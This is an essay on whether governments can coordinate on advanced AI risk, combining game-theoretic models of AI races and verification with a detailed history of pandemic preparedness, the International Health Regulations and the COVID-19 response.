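# Can governments coordinate on advanced AI risk? Evidence from pandemics, financial crises and US-Soviet nuclear arms control

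## The question, and how past cases can help answer it

International coordination on advanced AI means governments trying to adjust how they handle the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and their expected successors, because other governments do the same. It ranges from two ministries exchanging test results to a treaty with inspectors. Many who call for it see advanced AI as a slow-building risk, a danger that grows over years, with warnings available before the harm arrives. Governments have faced such dangers before. Public health experts warned of a pandemic well before 2020, some economists and regulators warned about American mortgage lending before 2007, and physicists warned of a nuclear arms race before the first atomic bomb fell on a city. Each time, officials had to decide whether to act on a forecast and whether they could count on others to act too.

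In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the safety of future AI, asked, "Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?" By elites he meant the leading decision-makers in government and business. He worried because otherwise clever people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and many who had believed that AI was near had not taken safety seriously. He also thought that elites had handled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War badly, and that AI might arrive suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

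For the hopeful side, Muehlhauser set out an argument whose structure he credited to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, without claiming that Shulman endorsed it. The argument is that visible signals will probably precede powerful AI, since performance in most fields improves smoothly; that leaders who see the signals will take safety measures, because an AI disaster would hurt them personally; and that those measures will be good enough. Muehlhauser doubted each step. He put the chance of no visible signals above 10 per cent, thought elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected the measures to fall short. His own answer in *Elites and AI*, a collection of other people's views that he called unrepresentative, was "probably not". He cited climate change for both sides, as a failure and as a danger on which governments spend heavily, which shows that a case can support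 either answer until someone examines what governments did and when.

### Risks that one government cannot handle alone

A single country can use its own laws to deal with much of the harm from present AI systems, such as biased decisions or breaches of privacy. Those laws cannot fully protect it from loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and its operators cannot correct or stop it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat loss of control as a public cost, because an uncontrolled system threatens the rival as well as the developer. A state that forbids dangerous development at home is therefore still exposed to an accident abroad.

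Misuse also crosses borders. One danger listed in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is that non-experts could use AI to create new weapons of mass destruction. Strict safeguards in one country do little to prevent this if an equally capable model without them is available in another.

There is also the race itself, in which each state cuts safety work for fear that the other will get ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this with a formula in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.) If safety work slows capability, whichever state does more of it becomes less secure, so both cut it to the minimum. But the formula leaves out the damage a catastrophe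 would do to the state itself, and whether states race depends heavily on how large they think that damage would be.

### A scale of coordination

Declarations, hotlines and treaties are easier to compare when ranked by how much they require of governments. At the lowest level, governments share information about an outbreak, a failing bank or a dangerous incident with an AI system, and each remains free to act as it likes. At the next level, governments agree on common standards, such as how much capital a bank should hold or how a developer should test a model, and each may or may not apply them at home.

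Binding limits go further, because states accept an obligation under international law to give something up or stay below a ceiling. Declarations and pledges create no such obligation. Verified limits are the highest level. They also let the parties check each other's compliance, either from outside with their own satellites, radars and sensors (national technical means) or by sending inspectors to the other side's facilities (on-site inspection).

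Some agreements are hard to place on this scale. The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on outbreaks, are legally binding, but much of what they require is reporting. A higher level also doesn't always bring more safety, since a working warning system may prevent more harm than a treaty that a party secretly ignores.

### Restraint and racing between two states

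James Miller, an economist and one of the pessimists in Muehlhauser's collection, imagined the American and Chinese militaries each deciding whether to build superhuman AI slowly or quickly, and feared that both would build it quickly. A simple example shows when that fear is justified. Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI programmes or race. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other faces the same payoffs.

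| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

When racing alone is worth 3 and the state thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice only when p is above 2/3. If the state puts p at 60 per cent, it races, because racing is worth 2.6 and restraint 2.4, even though it likes mutual restraint best. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither state gains by changing course alone.

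If a state gets 5 from racing alone, the expected value of racing is 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from holding back at every level of trust. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 2 each, although they would each get 4 if both held back. Assurances don't help, because even a state certain that its rival will hold back gains 1 by racing.

Even then, detection can make mutual restraint hold. Suppose the rival discovers cheating in time with probability d and responds by racing. The cheat gets 2 if caught and 5 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2d + 5(1 − d), or 5 − 3d. Mutual restraint holds when that is below 4, so when d exceeds 1/3. Inspectors who miss more than half of all violations could therefore still make an agreement worth keeping. The required probability rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 14, d would have to exceed 5/6.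 Some trust is necessary in any case, because a state that expects its rival to cheat may still do better by racing from the start.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds nearly the same threshold, about 32 per cent, in a fuller model with different payoffs. At that level, cheating would not be worth the risk, but about two in three secret breakouts would still succeed, which is not reassuring if a single success would be a disaster.

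In Gan's model, inspections that are frequent enough in the first year of a joint pause later become too slow. A country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader when the pause begins, but only 5.74 months two years later, because its computing power has kept growing. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the period to 31.8 months, and doubling it means the agreement is not worthwhile even at the start. Gan assumed the payoffs and costs, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact times.

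### Does racing alone pay 3 or 5?

Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher whom Muehlhauser quoted among the optimists, pointed out that nobody benefits if AI runs away and kills everyone. That is a reason to think racing alone is worth 3 in the example. Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND work out exactly when racing alone is worthwhile. In their model, the first country to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B, and both lose c if either accelerates at the expense of safety. A cautious country facing an accelerating one comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected gain by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if that increase is larger than c, and mutual caution becomes stable if c is larger.

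Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a catastrophe must be for a state to do better by pausing than by racing. In their model, if two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and there is little doubt that the technology can be built, a state that races alone has about an 82 per cent chance of winning. Under these assumptions, a state does better to pause when its rival pauses if a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Above about 8.9 times, it does better to pause even if its rival races. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a simpler model and expresses the threshold as a probability. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of it is enough to make mutual restraint stable.

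In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, undermines itself. The case assumes that superintelligence would overpower any military, but losing control of a system that strong would be ruinous, and rivals might go to war to stop its completion. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state does best if both hold back. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If a state scores 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone (their printed table reverses these two figures, contradicting their description), it does better to hold back when it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above 1/9. Their argument is weakest where it infers that states will hold back because the result could be ruinous. They describe a state that would build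 superintelligence unless it could get an agreement, because it puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent and the chance of a rival building it first at 20 per cent.

Nobody can measure most of these quantities, so governments act on beliefs about them, and those beliefs have to match for governments to coordinate. If one state thinks racing alone has a payoff of 3 and the other thinks it has a payoff of 5, the second will race, and the first will race too because it expects this. Roussel and colleagues see rising concern since 2023 in expert letters, opinion polls, a summit declaration and new government safety institutes. This is weak evidence that any state's payoffs have changed, since a government can sign a declaration or open an institute without giving up anything it wants.

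The example also rests on assumptions that real cases break:

- Each state acts as one person. In practice parties compete for office and firms for customers. In most of the exercises behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), states raced through companies.
- There are two states with equal payoffs, and each chooses once between two options. Repeated choices can sustain restraint through fear of retaliation. Abraham and colleagues caution that the arrival of AGI would end the game, so this works best when both sides expect many more rounds and earn more from joint caution in the meantime than from joint haste.
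- Detection costs nothing, raises no false alarms and reveals nothing else. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspection open enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets.

### When the least prepared country sets the level of safety

When more than two countries are involved, restraint or effort by most of them may not be enough. A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not contribute to it. Economists had usually assumed that its total supply was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described another possibility, the weakest-link good, where the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets.

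Disease surveillance comes close to this. Suppose nine out of ten countries would notice a new virus within a week, but the tenth would take two months. If the virus emerges in the tenth, travellers may carry it to the others before anyone raises the alarm, and better laboratories in those countries cannot make up for the lost weeks. The weakest-link rule describes only the worst case, though, because outbreaks also begin in well-prepared countries.

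A country that skimps on a weakest-link good lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, so it has less reason to leave the work to others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found this pattern in the laboratory. The experiment tested willingness to contribute, but the weakest country often lacks money or trained staff. Other countries then have a selfish reason to pay for the work there. In 1968, for example, the United States spent about $100 million on routine vaccination against smallpox, a disease it no longer had, and eradication abroad would end that expense (MIRI, *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, 2013).

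The same rule applies to loss of control of an AI system if one careless developer is enough to cause it. An agreement among nine out of ten capable states might then add little safety. But few states have the computing power and talent to build the most advanced systems, so there are fewer states to monitor than in public health.

### What to ask of each case

The smallpox example comes from an early attempt to answer Muehlhauser's question with history. MIRI asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to study how policy-makers had handled comparable events. He and Muehlhauser named six features that would make a case resemble the arrival of AGI: a threat with unpredictable timing, little prior experience of it, a hard problem of global coordination, a need for long preparation, a strong personal stake for policy-makers, and worldwide consequences. Sinick called the poor decisions before the 2008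 crisis "a small but significant challenge" to the hopeful view, because officials had neglected unlikely disasters and nobody thought it was their job to fill the gaps between agencies. He based this mainly on one book, and he offered his remarks on the Cuban missile crisis as a guess.

No case had all six features, and scholars dispute whether historical comparison is valid for AI at all. A more modest use of history is to put the same questions to every case and see which answers recur:

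- Who warned, and how clearly? A warning can change what a government thinks racing or delay will cost, but only if it reaches someone who understands it.
- Who could act? The people who saw the danger and those with the power to reduce it were often in different offices, or different countries.
- What did they do, and how far up the scale of coordination did it take them?
- What changed their minds? It might have been evidence, a frightening near miss, a new leader or the disaster itself.
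- How did the parties check compliance, and would they have caught a cheat in time to respond?
- How long did the arrangement last, and what ended it?

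## Pandemic preparedness before 2020

Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, and the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate it during the Cold War. The disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*, and some estimates are much higher. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936 through compulsory vaccination, but travellers could bring it back as long as it survived elsewhere. In 1958 Soviet delegates proposed a worldwide eradication campaign to the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO). The campaign had little money until 1966, when the member states voted to give it its own budget.

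### Why two rivals could eradicate smallpox

The Soviet Union mainly supplied vaccine to the WHO smallpox programme, about 1.4 billion doses over two decades. The United States supplied money and staff, especially for West and Central Africa, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led the programme. In an interview, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, Henderson said that his government at first opposed the effort and became involved indirectly, through American researchers who wanted to test a measles vaccine in Africa. Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) supported the study in return for enough vaccine for all its children, and the American aid agency was willing to pay. The larger measles programme that followed also included smallpox vaccination. From 1967 the whole smallpox campaign cost about $300 million.

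American and Soviet scientists had worked together before the smallpox eradication campaign. *Vaccine Diplomacy* recounts how, between 1956 and 1959, the American virologist Albert Sabin and Soviet colleagues, including Mikhail Chumakov, developed an oral polio vaccine and tested it on 10 million Soviet children. But good relations between scientists probably mattered less to the smallpox campaign than the fact that neither government had to give up a weapon or an industry to take part. In fact, the Soviet military kept developing smallpox as a weapon.

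The disease itself also made the work easier. It had no animal host, and most infected people developed a rash that a searcher could recognise without a laboratory. A vaccine had existed since 1796. According to *Re-assessing the Foundations*, health agencies came to see smallpox as a problem they could solve once manufacturers could produce large amounts of freeze-dried vaccine, which survived tropical heat. Success was easy to define, because it meant finding no more cases. Searchers found the last natural case in Somalia in 1977 and kept looking for two more years before the WHO's members declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

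Vaccination totals and official case counts could both mislead smallpox eradicators about their progress. *Smallpox*, a history of the strategy against the disease, reports that vaccinators in West and Central Africa and India gave more vaccinations than the census had counted people, yet smallpox kept spreading because much of the vaccine was poor. *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence* describes how, when Henderson questioned Bhutan's case figures, the WHO's regional office stalled for almost two years and then put forward a Bhutanese claim that the country had had no outbreak between 1954 and 1966.

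### What states promised after SARS

Preparing for an unknown disease has no end point. In late 2002 a new coronavirus appeared in southern China and caused severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). There were 8,096 cases and 774 deaths, according to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19. Governments had written the International Health Regulations (IHR) in 1969 to control six known diseases, so the rules did not require countries to report a new one.

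The revised regulations of 2005 closed that gap. States must now notify the WHO of any event that may be an international emergency and respond when the WHO asks them to verify a report, as *Lessons learnt from implementation of the International Health Regulations* explains. They must also build eight "core capacities", which include surveillance, laboratories and trained staff. All 194 WHO members accepted these duties. *International Health Regulations* (Ijaz, Kasowski and colleagues, 2012) called this an "unusual episode of international consensus". The rules took effect in June 2007. States had two years to assess which capacities they lacked and three more to build them, so the deadline was June 2012. A state with a justified need and a plan could have two more years, and the head of the WHO could grant another two after that.

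Of the 193 states that had to report, 64 said they had the core capacities, 81 asked for more time and 48 did not reply, according to *Toward a Common Secure Future*. In 2014 the WHO extended the deadline to 2016 for all 81. The true compliance rate may have been lower than one in three, because states graded themselves and nobody independent checked the results.

The regulations were legally binding, but they set no penalty for missing the deadline and guaranteed no funds to poor countries that admitted gaps. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* lists other explanations for noncompliance, including weak public health systems, competing priorities and weak international oversight. If global disease surveillance is only about as good as that of the weakest country, other states' failure to comply also endangered the 64 states that said they had.

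Governments had a duty to report outbreaks, but reporting one may immediately reduce a country's trade and tourism, while much of the benefit goes to other countries. Hallett found that states had little or no incentive to report and much to discourage them. More surveillance also produces more false alarms, which may eventually lead people to ignore a real one.

From 2016, states could invite foreign experts to score their defences in a Joint External Evaluation, but these visits were voluntary and states continued to assess themselves. Average self-assessment scores depend partly on which states report. In the WHO's Western Pacific region, the average fell from 72 per cent in 2022 to 66 per cent in 2023, while the number of states reporting rose from 19 to 26, according to *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities in WHO's Western Pacific*. These two averages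 alone therefore do not show whether preparedness got worse.

### Warnings and exercises, 2014 to 2019

The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa at the end of 2013 killed more than 11,000 people, and the WHO did not declare an international emergency until August 2014. Four international commissions reviewed what had gone wrong and urged states to build the core capacities that the regulations already required. In 2015 the British prime minister, David Cameron, warned that a future virus could be more aggressive and harder to contain, and said it was "time to wake up to that threat".

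In October 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. More than 950 people from government departments, health services, local emergency groups and prisons took part over three days. The scenario began in the seventh week of an outbreak that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise report called the country's plans and capability "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

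Hallett found that when a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017, nobody referred to that central conclusion. The committee asked for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to follow up the exercise. By August a senior official was warning that the health department had not committed enough resources to the work, and its deadline slipped from early 2018 to early 2019. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, and the ministers' committee never met again after February 2017. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

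American officials ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. In the scenario, a new influenza virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Participants disagreed about which federal agency was in charge and found that American manufacturers could not make enough protective equipment and medicine. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of political leaders and experts convened by the WHO and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory pandemic could kill 50 million to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy.

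Governments had clear warnings about the kind of danger they faced, some from their own staff. But nobody could tell them when a pandemic would come, which made it hard to prioritize preparing for one over work with a deadline.

### What prevention was worth

*The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016), the National Academy of Medicine report from one of the four commissions, proposed that the world spend an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness, against expected pandemic losses of more than $60 billion a year. According to Fierce Healthcare's *World economy could buckle under the strain of major disease outbreak*, about $3.4 billion would go to public health systems in low- and middle-income countries and $1 billion to research on vaccines, treatments, tests and protective equipment. The expected loss comes from a model made for the commission. El Turabi and Saynisch's *Modeling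 the Economic Threat of Pandemics* (2016) estimated that losses, averaged across many possible futures, would exceed $6 trillion over a century, or $60 billion a year.

The losses are more than 13 times the proposed spending. No programme would prevent all of them, but this one would pay for itself by preventing 7.5 per cent of a $60 billion loss. *Pandemic Risk*, by Fan, Jamison and Summers, also counts the value of lives lost and estimates the total at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of global income. The programme would then need to prevent less than 1 per cent of the loss. Both estimates are very uncertain, but even if the true loss were only a quarter of the lower one, the programme would break even by preventing 30 per cent of it.

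Governments spent very little on some forms of preparation. Between 2009 and January 2020, the UK's health research institute committed about £3.8 million to studies that scientists design in advance and keep ready for an outbreak. These studies can show early on how far a virus has spread and which treatments work. Covid-19 later cost the British government an estimated £376 billion or more, about 100,000 times as much. More research would not have prevented most of that cost, but it was a cheap form of preparation.

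Fan and colleagues found that most of the expected loss from influenza pandemics comes from rare, severe events. A politician who pays for prevention will therefore probably leave office before anyone sees a benefit.

### Voters reward relief but not prevention

Political scientists can test whether voters give credit for prevention by comparing American counties, which differ in how many natural disasters they suffer and how much federal money they receive. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They separated relief, which is spent after a disaster on things like payments to farmers who have lost crops, from preparedness, which is spent on limiting future damage through measures such as flood defences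 or emergency planning.

They then estimated this equation for each county and election:

Incumbent party's vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × its previous vote share + error

The county effect removes lasting differences between places, such as a coast that always has more hurricanes, and the year effect removes national swings. The remaining variation shows whether the president's party does better in a county when the government spends more there than usual. Spending is measured as the logarithm of dollars per person over the three years before the election, so an extra dollar counts for less where spending is already high.

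In the fullest version of the equation, β₂, the coefficient on relief, was 0.454. At that value, raising relief from $1 to $10 per person would gain the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in that county, or about one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimate for preparedness was −0.136, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap between the two effects was too large to be plausibly due to chance, though this does not prove that no voter cares about preparedness.

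Yet preparedness spending did reduce damage. A 1 per cent increase over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49 million. The extra spending was 1 per cent of $670 million, or $6.7 million, which gives a saving of a little over $7 for each dollar. Healy and Malhotra then added the savings in later cycles, assuming that money could otherwise earn 4 per cent a year and that defences lose 6 per cent of their value a year. The total came to about $15 per dollar. This is an average over the projects that officials chose to fund, and if they chose the best ones first, further spending would save less per dollar. The figure also comes from storms, floods and earthquakes, so it is weak evidence of the return on pandemic preparation.

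Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of almost 16 to 1. The study offers little evidence that voters' impatience explains this gap, since voters failed to reward preparedness even when officials began and finished a project within one presidential term. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Pandemic preparation consists mostly of shared goods, such as laboratories and stockpiles, so politicians should expect little credit for it.

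Gasper and Reeves (2011) examined presidential and state elections from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punish leaders for severe weather damage but react much more strongly to what those leaders do about it. Leaders can therefore win votes by handling a disaster well, so they have less to fear from having failed to prevent it.

After Exercise Cygnus, officials accepted the need for action but then let the work lapse. Elections cannot fully explain this, but they may help to explain why nobody in power faced consequences for it before 2020. Much of the public could not have complained, because the government did not share the findings widely. The body that represents local councils obtained the report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court.

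### Did countries with better scores lose fewer people?

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security charity, and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found that the two measures were closely correlated (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but neither predicted Covid-19 deaths well. Up to July 2020, the index had a correlation of 0.31 with deaths per million people, so countries with better scores had, if anything, reported more deaths.

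The relationship between index scores and death rates changed as the pandemic went on. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the larger European Union countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, higher scores correlated with higher death rates (0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 higher scores correlated with lower death rates (−0.55). Early death rates partly reflect which countries the virus reached first, and that may depend more on international air traffic than on the quality of a country's laboratories.

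Two other distortions make well-prepared countries look worse. These countries tend to be rich and therefore to have older populations, whom Covid-19 was much more likely to kill. They also count their dead more completely. If one country loses 1,000 people per million and records them all, while another loses 1,500 and records a third, the second will report 500 deaths per million and appear to have done twice as well. True deaths worldwide were at least three times the reported number, according to a study cited in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* linked the deaths missing from official counts to countries' scores for detecting disease.

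Ledesma and colleagues (2023) corrected for both age and under-reporting and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths. This is better evidence than the early comparisons, though it still cannot separate preparedness from other advantages of rich and well-governed countries. The finding also holds only on average, and the top-ranked country lost more people than most other rich countries. The index measured what a government had available, but its leaders might not use it, and it might not suit the disease that arrived.

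### Britain prepared for influenza

The second problem was in the UK, which Hallett concluded had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, on the assumption that officials could treat the sick and manage the deaths but could not stop the spread. Officials thought the plan would work for other respiratory diseases, and some summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Sally Davies, the chief medical officer for most of that decade, could not recall any debate about including other diseases.

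Britain did have a separate programme for rare and deadly infections such as Ebola and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease. Its staff tested suspected patients, traced their contacts and isolated the infected, but only in small numbers. The new centres for airborne infections had eight beds in total. Nobody had planned for a disease that needed those methods and spread as widely as influenza. Exercise Cygnus did not reveal the gap because its scenario started in the seventh week of the outbreak, which gave participants no chance to stop it early.

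Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, simulated a MERS outbreak in England with 50 cases and about 650 contacts. Officials discussed how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people during its own outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department gave nobody responsibility for the actions, and it completed neither the paper nor the comparison. It had also suspended separate work on quarantine in East Asia because of its workload.

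Influenza was, and still is, the largest predictable pandemic risk, and Hallett accepted that no one could reasonably expect full preparation for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19. But the inquiry's criticism does not depend on anyone having predicted the virus. After SARS, British exercises and a 2005 report by the country's health protection agency had already pointed to contact tracing, quarantine and spare staff, which would all be useful against many diseases.

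Governments seem to have learned more from direct experience than from reports. After its MERS outbreak, South Korea built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and after SARS, Taiwan prepared to do the same. Britain had one confirmed case of SARS and three of Ebola, none of which spread. The 2009 swine flu pandemic did reach Britain, but it was so mild that much of the stockpiled vaccine and protective equipment went unused. Hallett thought the pandemic had left the government with a false sense of security.

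## The COVID-19 response and the unfinished pandemic treaty

The WHO learned of a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019, without notification from the Chinese government. Wuhan's health commission had sent hospitals two urgent notices the day before, and a Chinese business publication reported on one of them. Taiwan's disease control agency saw the news and emailed the WHO to ask about it. A service that scans the internet for signs of disease picked up a translation of the report, and the WHO's China office noticed a public bulletin describing 27 cases. This chronology comes from *COVID-19* (2021), a review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response. WHO members had requested the review, and former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia led it.

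The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and for formal verification on 3 January. Chinese officials then described 44 cases, and the WHO alerted every government on 5 January, six days after the notices in Wuhan. That is fast for a system that depends on states to report on themselves.

### The genome and the missing patient data

Other countries now needed the virus's genome to test for it, and evidence about whether it spread between people. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded almost the whole genome by 2 January. But China's National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission, according to *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak*, an Associated Press investigation in the Los Angeles Times (2020). Officials later said they had wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus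 and to have four state laboratories confirm the result. A later Associated Press investigation, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), found that as early as 6 January, health officials in Beijing closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus.

On 11 January Zhang Yongzhen, who led a laboratory in Shanghai, published the genome without waiting for the authorities. The government laboratories released theirs the next day. Scientists in Thailand had already found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but, until these releases, had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

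China took at least two more weeks to give the WHO detailed data on patients. In recordings of internal meetings, the WHO's head in China complained that his office was getting information only 15 minutes before state television broadcast it. In public the WHO praised China's openness, probably hoping to get more information. Its officials also believed that China was technically meeting its legal obligations. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response, found that some of the regulations' requirements on sharing information were too vague, so a state could comply while disclosing very little.

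Chinese data compiled afterwards suggest that the outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold from 2 to 30 January, doubling about every four days. At that rate, it grew roughly fivefold in the nine days between the first sequencing of the genome and its publication. Publishing sooner would have helped only if other governments had used the time, and most made little use of the weeks after publication.

### A month after the alarm

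The strongest warning the WHO can give under the International Health Regulations is to declare a public health emergency of international concern. Its director-general decides after hearing from a committee of experts. On 22 and 23 January the committee split over whether to recommend a declaration, although Chinese experts had confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people. On 30 January the committee recommended one, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency. There were then 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January.

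The committee said on 30 January that countries could still stop the virus if they detected cases early, isolated the sick, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. Most countries did not try, and the Independent Panel called February "a lost month". By the end of February, 53 countries had confirmed cases, and by 11 March there were 118,000 cases in 114 countries.

A few governments had begun responding before the declaration. The Independent Panel reports that Thailand opened its emergency centre by 4 January, Viet Nam's deputy prime minister ordered an action plan on 16 January, and Singapore set up a cross-ministry task force on 22 January, the day before its first confirmed case. Most of the early responders had lived through SARS or MERS. In a review of 28 countries, those that acted early and comprehensively had fewer deaths per person than those that waited. The comparison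 cannot isolate the effect of timing, because the early responders also had experienced staff and plans that suited a coronavirus.

According to the Independent Panel, many governments failed to act in February because they did not understand the threat or know what to do about it, and because waiting seemed less damaging than acting while they were unsure how bad the disease would be. The evidence they gathered while waiting was also misleading. Early tests went mainly to people with symptoms who had recently been in Wuhan, so they mostly found travellers and missed local spread. Hospital admissions rose only after the virus had been spreading for some time. In the first week of March, the American epidemic was doubling every 2.68 days. At that rate, a government that waited two more weeks for clearer evidence would face about 37 times as many infections.

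The declaration did not change this calculation because it did not oblige governments to act. It allowed the WHO to recommend measures, but a government that ignored them broke no rule and lost no money. The regulations also focus more on what states should avoid than on what they should do, since their drafters wanted to protect countries that report outbreaks from needless trade and travel bans. On 30 January, the committee recommended no travel restrictions. By 23 March, 174 countries and territories had imposed some, according to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. Scholars still disagree about whether indiscriminate border closures broke the regulations.

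Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, though the regulations did not define the word. Many governments acted that month, apparently in response to the spread of the disease rather than to his announcement. Italy had imposed strict measures the day before, with its hospitals already under strain, and many other governments moved only when their own hospitals began to fill or they saw what was happening nearby. A legal duty to respond might have helped in February, though most states had missed the deadline for building the core capacities they were already required to have.

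### Shared research and scarce supplies

Scientists and their funders coordinated much better than governments did. The WHO published a test protocol on 13 January, two days after the virus's genome was published. By 20 January, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) was sponsoring early vaccine candidates from Moderna and Oxford University. Donors had set up CEPI in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic, to fund vaccine research. In April experts thought a vaccine was at least 12 to 18 months away, but several candidates were in advanced trials by July. By June a large British trial had shown that dexamethasone, a common steroid, worked against the disease. Central banks also cooperated, with the US Federal Reserve supplying dollars to its foreign counterparts.

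Countries could share genomes without giving up anything their own people needed, but each mask sent abroad left one fewer at home. In early February 2020 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, warned of delays of four to six months for masks and protective suits. By March manufacturing capacity was about 40 per cent short of what the world needed. Production was concentrated in a few countries, and stockpiles built after the 2009 influenza pandemic had run down. By April, 75 countries had put controls on exports of medical supplies and medicines. Governments that expected others to stop exporting had good reason to stop first, and each new ban strengthened that expectation.

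Countries that could not outbid others did better by buying together. The African Union created a joint purchasing platform, and a supply system run by the United Nations and the WHO eventually delivered half of the essential supplies that reached low- and middle-income countries.

In April 2020 the WHO and its partners launched COVAX, a joint scheme to buy vaccines and distribute them fairly. It aimed to buy 2 billion doses and deliver them to people in 190 countries by the end of 2021. By mid-March 2021 it had shipped 30 million, or 1.5 per cent of the target, while several rich countries and the European Union had reserved enough to cover their populations twice over. COVAX had too little money early on to secure its place in the queue, and India, one of the largest potential producers, exported less as its own epidemic grew. The scheme delivered its billionth dose in January 2022, so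 it had delivered less than half of its target by the deadline.

### New rules after the disaster

In May 2021 the Independent Panel asked governments to adopt a pandemic convention within six months, while their determination was highest. The panel knew that at least 11 panels and commissions had written 16 reports on pandemic preparedness since 2009, and that governments had never carried out most of the recommendations.

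The first new binding rules came three years later, in June 2024, when WHO members agreed to amend the International Health Regulations. The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and committed states to set up a committee to help with compliance and national authorities to carry out the rules. The WHO still can't compel a country to act when it declares a pandemic emergency. Amendments to the regulations bind members by default unless they reject them in time. These took effect for most states in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

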